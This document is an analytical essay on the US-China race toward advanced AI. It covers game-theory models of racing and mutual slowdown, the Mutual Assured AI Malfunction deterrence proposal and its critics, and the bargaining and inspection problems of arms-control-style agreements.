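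They also consider races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's brings roughly 5% more of world output, but AI that is 10% better brings 20% more. They argue that a country gains least from another step when it is level with its rival, and that each can cancel the other's gains by matching them. This seems right only if each can see what the other is doing. If one side can get a few steps ahead in secret, momentum makes those steps very valuable.

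Goldstein and Salib's remedy is a joint US-Chinese frontier AI laboratory, with equal control and equal shares of the profits. An arrangement like this might be necessary even if AI were perfectly safe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an agreement could remove the risk of losing control of AI and still leave states afraid that a small lead would grow and upset the balance of power.

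### The Cold War precedent

*Before parity*, an essay from spring 2026, argues from nuclear history that credible talks on controlling AI will not be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the same broad chronology, in which the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s and the era of arms control came later.

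The timing of US-Soviet arms control only partly fits the parity argument. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations on how President Trump should approach AI talks with China notes that US-Soviet negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The two countries signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty the next year, when the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

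By 1962, however, the United States could no longer count on destroying every Soviet missile before launch. The leader's inability to stop the follower may therefore have done more than equality to bring about the 1963 agreements. But the fright of the Cuban missile crisis could explain those agreements just as well, so this one rivalry can't settle the question.

People disagree in a similar way about chip controls. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby supported them in 2022 but now thinks they have failed. The Wire China reports that he wants the United States and China to agree on AI safety, as the Cold War powers did on nuclear weapons. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Mallaby estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind and suggests that this matters less than how quickly each country puts AI to use.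 Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, replies that they have more effect as frontier models need more chips. He thinks faster adoption could not make up for a gap of 18 to 24 months. If McGuire is right, the United States has a reason to delay negotiating until its position is stronger.

### When rivals slow down together

Goldstein and Salib assume that the two countries can cancel the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two rivals would slow down if nobody could enforce an agreement.

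The players are two firms. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disaster, stays the same or rises as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster, racing raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

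Take the simplest case, in which the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that g is a half, α is 40% a year and β is 30%. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, they move at half speed and profits grow by 5%. Slowing down together therefore costs each firm 5 points of growth. Slowing down alone costs 20, because the firm loses half of its own 40 and the rival still takes the full 30. This gives three regions:

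- If the hazard is below 5% a year, only racing is stable. Neither firm wants to slow down even if the other would.
- Between 5% and 20%, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm slows down if it expects the other to, and otherwise races.
- Above 20%, only pacing is stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

In general the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, so faster safety progress lowers both. In the example, they fall to 2% and 8% if g is 0.8. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race just as bad.

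Fiercer rivalry can also help. If β rises from 30% to 38%, the lower boundary falls from 5% to 1%, because firms that mostly take profits from each other gain little by racing together. By contrast, in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, where neither team can reward the other for slowing down, greater enmity makes the winner less careful.

When the firms pace, they behave as follows:

- A follower that is strictly behind races until it draws level.
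- The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. If the threshold gets there first, the leader moves along with it while the follower closes the gap.
- Tied firms race if they are below the threshold, keep pace with it once they reach it, and pause together if they are slightly above it. If they are too far above it, both race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

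The leader therefore lets the follower draw level, because it expects the follower to slow down afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead loses about 1.5% of the value of its future profits if it slows down and its rival then keeps racing. By their formula, it gains about 7% if the rival then slows down too.

Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. The table continues the invented example, with future profits discounted at 20% a year. A one-year lead is the amount of progress a firm makes in a year at full speed.

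| Hazard per year | Stable patterns | Largest lead the leader will give up | Longest delay before rivals see progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | racing | none | none |
| 8% | racing or pacing | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 12% | racing or pacing | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 16% | racing or pacing | 3.1 years | 7.0 years |
| Above 20% | pacing | any | any |

At a hazard of 12%, a leader at the threshold slows down if it is one year ahead, and the follower draws level two years later. If the leader is two years ahead, it races forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in general, widening the gap never turns a racing leader into one that slows down. This result is probably the best formal support for the parity argument. It applies to the middle region, since above the upper boundary a leader at the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

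### Hidden progress and trust

The last column of the table comes from a version of the model in which a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival notices and races in response. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The delay can be as long as 3.5 years at a hazard of 12%, but only about five months at 6%. Joint racing is stable whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could make pacing easier by letting outside evaluators track their internal systems.

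*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which appeared two months earlier, is about firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. If each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse because each firm prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too, though very fast detection removes this problem.

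Parity may not be enough for a truce. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

### A follower with a lower top speed

Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have the same top speed and neither can interfere with the other, so the model doesn't cover a follower whose speed the leader has capped. Simple arithmetic suggests that a cap weakens the leader's reason to slow down. When both firms in the example slow from full speed to half speed, the leader gives up 20 points of growth but gets 15 back because its rival has slowed down too. If an embargo holds the follower to three-quarters of full speed, the follower can slow by only a quarter, which is worth 7.5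 points to the leader. The leader then slows down only if the hazard is above 12.5%, compared with 5% without the embargo. If the embargo holds the follower to half speed, an agreement wouldn't slow it any further, so the leader gets nothing back and slows down only if the hazard is above 20%.

Governments may not behave like this. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, and say only that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. Their race has no finishing line, and a firm that falls behind earns less but never comes under its rival's control. A government that fears domination might race mainly to avoid losing. Capping the follower would remove that fear and could make the leader more willing to slow down, as Amodei hopes. Whether a cap helps or hurts therefore depends on how much the leader is racing out of fear and how much to gain from being further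 ahead.

### Whether a close race is safer

Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues the opposite. He says that if the race is tight, any arms-control agreement would be "extremely unstable", because either side could break out and reach superintelligence first. Closely matched rivals also have less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a tie is riskier than a gap when enmity is moderate.

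*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* itself argues that a pause can be stable no matter how close the race is. If one country pauses, the other is sure to finish first by building, so its temptation to cheat depends only on the value of winning and on how likely and how bad a disaster would be. For example, if a country thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, it should keep to the pause when the chance of disaster is above 10%. Katzke and Futerman similarly call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. When the danger is low, though, the country more likely to win may prefer a race to a mutual pause.

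In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win. A close race makes a mutual pause possible at a lower level of fear of disaster, but the pause depends on trust until that fear is much greater. If one state has a large lead, both need to fear disaster more before they will pause, but once they do, neither has to trust the other.

Much of the danger in a close race comes from each side's hope of breaking the tie. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a tie that nobody can break, because every developer publishes its findings immediately. Three developers then take 69 months to get through the most dangerous period instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Real developers publish late and keep some research private. A joint laboratory would be closer to immediate sharing than two secret programmes that happen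 to be level.

Supporters of parity can reply that a frustrated follower is more dangerous than an equal. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports this when enmity is high, and the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han supports it weakly. *Before parity* argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. The reply is stronger against a policy that leaves the follower somewhat behind than against denial strong enough to make the follower give up.

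A leader that accepts the parity argument need not lift its chip controls before negotiating. Lifting them first could leave the follower well placed to race and under no obligation to stop, whereas the leader could offer the chips in return for inspections. *Before parity* recommends smaller steps while the United States is still ahead. For example, when a new model crossed an agreed capability threshold, the United States would pause to let defences catch up, and Beijing would promise to do the same if one of its own models took the lead.

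## The view that each side can stop the other

The views so far are mostly about the leader stopping the follower. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the follower can also stop the leader without starting a war, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

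Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, and its rivals are well behind. If the state keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons that its rivals can't resist. If it loses control, the system endangers them too. The rivals can't rely on a promise of peaceful use, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this sabotage has less reason to try.

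A rival would escalate its sabotage in stages, from covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down.

In Snyder's terms, MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because each side threatens to make the other's project fail. It doesn't depend on retaliation, although its name echoes MAD, which is deterrence by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would last some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

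Hendrycks and his co-authors think some such standoff will arise by default, but that states would have to work to keep it stable. They want states to:

- tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how their response would escalate
- build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take it as a bid for dominance
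- let rivals verify what large data centres are doing, for example through inspections

### What a weaker state can do

Damaging a frontier AI project takes far fewer resources than building one. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has little hope of competing.

During the war between the United States and Iran, Fortune (2026) reported in March that Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran is nowhere near the frontier of AI, yet it disrupted a leading American cloud company. But the data centres were close to Iran, and the two countries were already at war, so the strikes don't show whether a follower could do the same to data centres in the United States, or would dare to in peacetime.

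A follower that can sabotage the leader has less to fear from losing the race. In the worked example, losing left the follower 0.6 worse off than winning. Suppose it thinks it has a 10% chance of stopping the leader even after its own programme has failed, and that a race nobody wins is as good for it as victory. Losing then leaves it 0.54 worse off on average, and it no longer rushes at any level of h. It works carefully until h reaches about 0.53 and then concedes. But with enmity at 0.8, the follower would still rush over a wide range of h. The calculation also leaves out the resources sabotage would take and any retaliation, which could easily outweigh the benefit.

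### What each side has to believe

MAIM restrains a leader only if the leader believes that its rivals can see its project, can disrupt it for long enough, and will act in time. Barnett and Scher similarly say that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. A follower has to expect the leader to back down instead of going to war.

Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS article, put rough numbers on these beliefs for the United States and China:

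- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

These multiply to about 25%. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, and the beliefs affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, and the United States is more likely to back down if China also limits its own AI.

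Delaney also notes that MAIM works only if AI improves at the right speed. If superintelligence arrives within days, China may not notice in time. If it takes many years, the United States may never get far enough ahead to frighten China into sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the middle case is most likely. They expect the decisive stage to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, and they cite projections that this stage would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

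### Seeing the other side's project

Rivals may often misjudge each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, which also depends on algorithms that are much harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials. Work is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could take effect before outsiders understood it.

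Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A government might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new training method and do nothing. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that hidden cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that its rival has already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win a war, the mutual optimism that Fearon described.

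Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and prepare attacks anyway, so it is better to agree on ways to share information. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. A standoff that depends on watching the other side is especially vulnerable to bad information.

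Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but this is circular. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, so it would need the inspections first. Without them, it would have to threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail.

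Poor visibility is probably a smaller problem for China than for the United States. Arnold judges that American laboratories have lax security, whereas China's closed system makes spying harder. American leaders may therefore have good reason to believe that China can track their progress, but be unsure whether they can track China's. In that case, MAIM would restrain the leading side more than the trailing side.

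### How quickly a project recovers

Even a very damaging attack may not cause a long delay. Abecassis argues that developers could restart an interrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both countries usually continued development more slowly, and he had yet to see sabotage halt it. These exercises show what participants think is plausible, which is weak evidence of what would happen.

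Physical damage takes longer to repair. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, Amazon would need months to restore its services in the Gulf. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting data centres and chip supplies would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research.

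How long a delay a side needs to cause depends on the gap and on whether the other side responds in kind. If a follower is six months behind, as in Gan's model, and sets the leader back by six months, it catches up. If the leader then does the same to the follower, the gap returns and both finish later. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggests that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage too, because it also narrows the gap. A follower might well prefer theft, since it gains a model and risks less than by attacking a data centre.

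Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a deeper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it has little to lose by trying. By Alexander George's formula, a state that values dominance at 100 and would lose an investment of 10 if sabotaged is deterred only if it thinks sabotage is at least 91% likely to succeed.

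Rivals would have to threaten something besides the project to deter a more determined state. Abecassis warns that MAIM would then become deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of war. But he adds that leaders who dislike risk might give up at a lower chance of failure than such formulas suggest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Threats against the most dangerous methods might push it towards safer ones. It would also have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than preventing superintelligence, which the word "assured" suggests MAIM would do.

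### Where the red line is

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could pick a point at which to attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is an unmistakable event. The United States could advance in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. Sabotage is clearly justified at that point, they argue. But AI already does part of this work, and its share can grow without any obvious jump. Abecassis adds that once AI research is fully automated, there may be little time left to respond. A state also could not easily avoid crossing the line by leaving dangerous abilities out of its models, because a model that is better at programming in general is also likely to be better at AI research.

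According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a red line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. IAPS gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft but is more cautious because of that uncertainty.

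In both examples, the defender would notice the provocation, but how it would respond is uncertain. With AI, a rival may also be unsure whether a provocation has happened, and being vague about its response doesn't help it find out.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and a line there would leave more time to respond. But it would also block many beneficial uses of AI and give a state that hopes to win the race more reason to reject it.

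### Sabotage and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader may be able to deter the sabotage. In 2018, the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The three RAND authors also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

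Hendrycks and Khoja think that a clear ladder makes such a war less likely because it lets states show their concern in small steps before doing anything drastic. They reject the RAND authors' description of MAIM as coercive, arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and that sabotaging it is self-defence. In response to the worry that AI attacks could be hard to trace, they say that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who is responsible.

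That last reply conflicts with the idea of a ladder. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project with less risk of retaliation, but the target doesn't learn whose red line it has crossed or how to make the attacks stop. It might even mistake the sabotage for an accident. For sabotage to work as a warning, the attacker has to identify itself, at least in private, and accept the risk of a response.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to this kind of deterrence, also worry that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then stop a rival only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want AI projects to remain somewhat vulnerable, even though every company and government has its own reasons to protect them.

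Some RAND researchers recommend the opposite. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so neither side would face a sudden moment of defeat. He reads most reports as indicating that Chinese experts don't expect one either.

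If Mazarr is right, there is little reason for sabotage and little harm in preventing it. If he is wrong, a leader that protects its data centres takes away the follower's easiest way to stop it. A follower that saw this coming might attack before the protections were complete.

### The "suicide region"

Sabotage would seem unnecessary if the fear of a shared disaster were enough to restrain a race. In a model first posted in December 2025, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why it may not be. Two states can each deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and with probability π the system is safe and gives its owner a prize worth V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs both states D. In the simplest version, the state that doesn't deploy gets no share of the prize. Each state compares two payoffs:

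- If it deploys first, it expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- If its rival deploys first, it expects −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. A state therefore deploys first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose π is 0.8, the prize is worth 20 and deployment costs 8. If a disaster would cost 100, a state expects −12 from deploying first and −20 from letting its rival do so. If a disaster would cost 1,000, the expected payoffs are −192 and −200. Deploying first is better by 8 in both cases, even though its expected payoff is negative.

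Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a state deploys first for any prize above 10. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above 35 when a disaster would mean a loss of 100, or above 260 when the loss would be 1,000. A larger disaster therefore widens the suicide region without making either state more careful.

In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back can expect to survive as long as its rival also fears retaliation, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −20. With the same numbers, where π is now the chance that a first strike succeeds, a state would attack only for a prize above 35 or 260. A more destructive war therefore makes an attack less likely.

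The problem can get worse if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. Deploying first then has an extra benefit of 0.1 × D, which is 10 for the smaller disaster and 100 for the larger one, so the states that worry most about a disaster would have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan concludes that a limited AI accident might speed up the race, unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

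The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −12. In the earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, a large enough shared loss can make mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that the states in that model are deciding whether to start a race, whereas in this model the race is already under way and each state expects the other to go ahead.

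Neither state in Tan's model can stop the other, but MAIM would allow exactly that. Suppose, going beyond the model, that a state that waits has a chance q of permanently stopping its rival, in which case both get 0. It now deploys first only if

πV − I > q(1 − π)D

The size of the disaster no longer cancels out. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, a state does better to wait once it has more than a 40% chance of stopping its rival. If the loss would be 1,000, a 4% chance is enough. Even unreliable sabotage could therefore restrain two states that fear disaster enough. This is a stronger argument for MAIM than the comparison with nuclear weapons, though it assumes that sabotage is free, permanent and safe from retaliation. If sabotage only delays the rival, the states soon face the same choice again, but they have had more time for safety research, which raises π in Tan's model.

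Making AI projects resilient would reduce q and bring the suicide region back. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, the losing state would keep much of what it values, which offers another way to avoid that region. In Tan's model, if the loser gets 40% of the prize, the prize must exceed 50 instead of 10 before either state deploys just to be first. If the two share it equally, neither gains anything by going first. Whether to keep projects vulnerable or protect them therefore depends heavily on how much each government expects to keep if it comes second.

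## Whether a follower that can be denied can strike a lasting bargain

A government that knew how much it would keep after coming second would have less reason to race or to sabotage its rival. An agreement could settle this in advance, with the follower holding back and the leader giving it money, technology or influence in return. In the worked example, both sides could gain from such a deal, assuming they would honor it.

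Suppose the leader pays the follower in yearly instalments not to build. While the follower's programme is paused, its chips age, its engineers find other jobs, and the leader learns more about the follower's suppliers. If these changes raise the chance of denial per period from 0.3 to 0.7, the follower would not resume building even without payment, so the leader has no reason to send the next instalment. This is the leader's commitment problem, and a follower that foresees it will not sign. Paying everything at the start doesn't help, because the follower could take the money and go back to building.

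### Payments that keep the follower's threat alive

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager show how such a deal can unravel. The leader pays the follower not to do research, and the gap between them widens. Once the gap is so wide that the follower would stay out of the race unpaid, the leader will stop paying. Anticipating this, the follower would restart research just before then, so the leader would stop paying a little before that, and so on back to the first payment. If discoveries are rare, though, the payments can last long enough for the deal to survive.

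Under the proposed alternative, the leader shares knowledge in exchange for the follower dropping out of the race. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. The follower gives up its chance of finishing first, but it could always rejoin the race from as close behind as when it stopped, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

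A sharing agreement works only if the gap between leader and follower is the right size. In one example, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing, so they can agree only at a gap of two. In Stafford and Trager's model, neither state can stop the other's research, but a leader that gained this power would have much the same reason to stop sharing as one that had pulled far ahead.

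One historical precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology. Several other countries objected, and they had something to trade because they could have built a bomb within a few years. The final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear power. However, some studies have found that states receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons.

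Spaniel (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about when a state can win concessions for not building nuclear weapons. If its rival can credibly threaten preventive war, or if building is too expensive, the state doesn't build and gets nothing in return. The rival offers concessions only in the range between these two cases, and they last because ending them would cause the state to build. An AI follower that the leader can certainly stop is outside that range.

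The leader's government may also change as new officials replace those who made the promise, and power may change the aims of those who stay. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. CNAS (2019) had a similar concern about promises of sanctions relief, and recommended that American presidents consult Congress more closely about nonproliferation deals to make later sanctions less likely to undo them.

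### Too little ability and too much

Some states have used nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, as a bargaining chip. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, cites a 1975 American intelligence assessment that allies including West Germany, Italy and South Korea had demanded more military help by suggesting they might otherwise go nuclear. Volpe argues that such a state has to convincingly threaten to build a bomb if its demands are refused, while also convincingly promising not to if they are met. As the state gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more convincing but its promise becomes less so.

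For this reason, Volpe thinks a state's bargaining position is strongest when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Going further brings diminishing returns, because the state has to do more to prove its restraint and a mature programme is harder to redirect.

The nearest equivalent in AI may be a follower that can make usable chips in quantity but would still need years of visible construction to finish. If it had less capacity than this, the leader could dismiss its threat to finish as a bluff. A follower much closer to finishing has trouble reassuring anyone, because a nearly finished model is only a file and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

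Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), find that states are most likely to make a nonproliferation deal when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or close to success, rather than in between. A late deal has to be more generous, but a harsher threat backs it, because breaking it would bring immediate conflict and not just sanctions. In an earlier model of theirs, the rival watches the programme and attacks only when success seems imminent. A half-finished programme may therefore be too valuable to give up for a small concession, but not advanced enough to make the threat of attack believable.

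Bas and Coe also find that the prospect of a late deal can prevent an early one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most the leader can credibly promise today is worth 20 to the follower, and a late deal would be worth 50. The follower loses 5 by continuing. If it thinks it has a 70% chance of getting far enough for the late deal, continuing is worth 0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30, so the follower refuses the early deal. At 40%, continuing is worth only 15, so it accepts.

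A follower that fears being stopped is less confident of reaching the stage at which it could ask for more, which can help the leader get an early agreement. But the agreement is hard to sustain, because the follower's weakness also gives the leader less reason to keep its side.

A stronger threat can also make the leader's promise less credible from the start. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. The steps a state takes to convince its target that it will punish defiance tend to make the target doubt that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly notes that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how one counts, and argues that many fail because the target expects to be punished whether or not it complies.

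Pauly gives three reasons for this expectation, all of which could apply to chip controls:

- The leader may have other demands. A follower that accepts limits on AI might remain under embargo because of a dispute over trade or territory.
- Other parties can punish too. A president's promise doesn't bind a hostile legislature or the allies that make essential equipment.
- Complying can reveal wrongdoing. A follower that declares all its chips may have to admit that it smuggled some of them, which could bring new penalties.

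*The Art of Coercion* proposes three remedies: tying each punishment to one demand, showing control over others who might punish the target, and telling the target what the coercer already knows. For example, if the leader showed the follower a list of the smuggled chips the leader already knew about, the follower could declare those chips without revealing anything new.

### Bluffing about self-reliance

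A follower can get better terms by exaggerating how well it could cope with an embargo. In the worked example, one such bluff was worth about 0.16. Even asking for talks can look like weakness. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government seeming too eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions on other matters.

Sometimes a follower would rather look weaker than it is. A leader that believes its embargo is about to stop working may tighten the controls or attack while it can. The follower may also hope to keep buying chips from a leader that wants it to stay dependent. It might therefore play down its progress to export officials while boasting about it to negotiators, which gives the leader good reason to ignore both accounts.

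To be convincing, evidence of self-reliance has to cost a bluffer more than it would gain by being believed, while costing a self-reliant follower less. In the example, it would have to cost the bluffer more than 0.16. Some expensive actions fail this test:

- **Building chip factories** shows that the follower is determined, but a dependent follower needs new factories more than a self-reliant one does.
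- **Announcing an advanced chip** proves little, since a factory may be able to make a few good samples at enormous expense.
- **Turning down foreign chips** is better evidence, because it hurts a follower in proportion to its need for them. However, a government might accept this loss for a few years to give its own chipmakers customers.
- **Exporting its own chips in large numbers** is probably the best evidence. Foreign buyers can test the chips, and every chip sold abroad is one that a follower short of chips badly needs at home. The exports also reveal nothing about stockpiles or smuggling routes.

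Even large exports wouldn't show that the follower can replace broken foreign machines in its factories. To prove that, it would have to let outsiders into those factories.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspections can expose a country's weaknesses as well as its cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control, because a deal has to be transparent enough to catch cheating but not so transparent that it endangers the inspected country.

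Their model gives a condition for the first requirement. If discounting is left out, a country keeps a deal when

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the leader could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were punished for cheating, and k is the cost of a period of arming.

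Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 40, k is 1 and S is 10. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3, so monitoring has to catch at least 22% of unfinished attempts in each period. Now suppose monitoring this thorough also shows the leader exactly where to strike or what to embargo, and that using this knowledge would gain it 12. The whole deal saves only 10, so the leader would break it. Less thorough monitoring might remove that temptation, but the follower would then cheat.

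Inspecting a follower that fears denial can make denial more likely to work. Inspectors counting its chips would learn how many are foreign, how old they are and how often they fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which might reveal hidden facilities. The leader would also learn from those records which suppliers to cut off. The harm is probably greatest for a follower whose vulnerability to denial is uncertain, because one known to be either self-reliant or helpless has less to hide.

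Governments have acted on this fear. Coe and Vaynman find that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed how weak its forces were. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it was not hiding banned weapons, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The outside world could not be sure that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the 2003 war.

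The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 kinds of weapons technology. Agreements were rarest where outsiders could not easily tell military from civilian use and the technology was common throughout the economy and the armed forces, as with drones and cyber weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places AI computing between the easy and hard cases. A big cluster of chips is a conspicuous industrial site, but it may serve customers, spies and the military at the same time. Inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how reliable its chips are.

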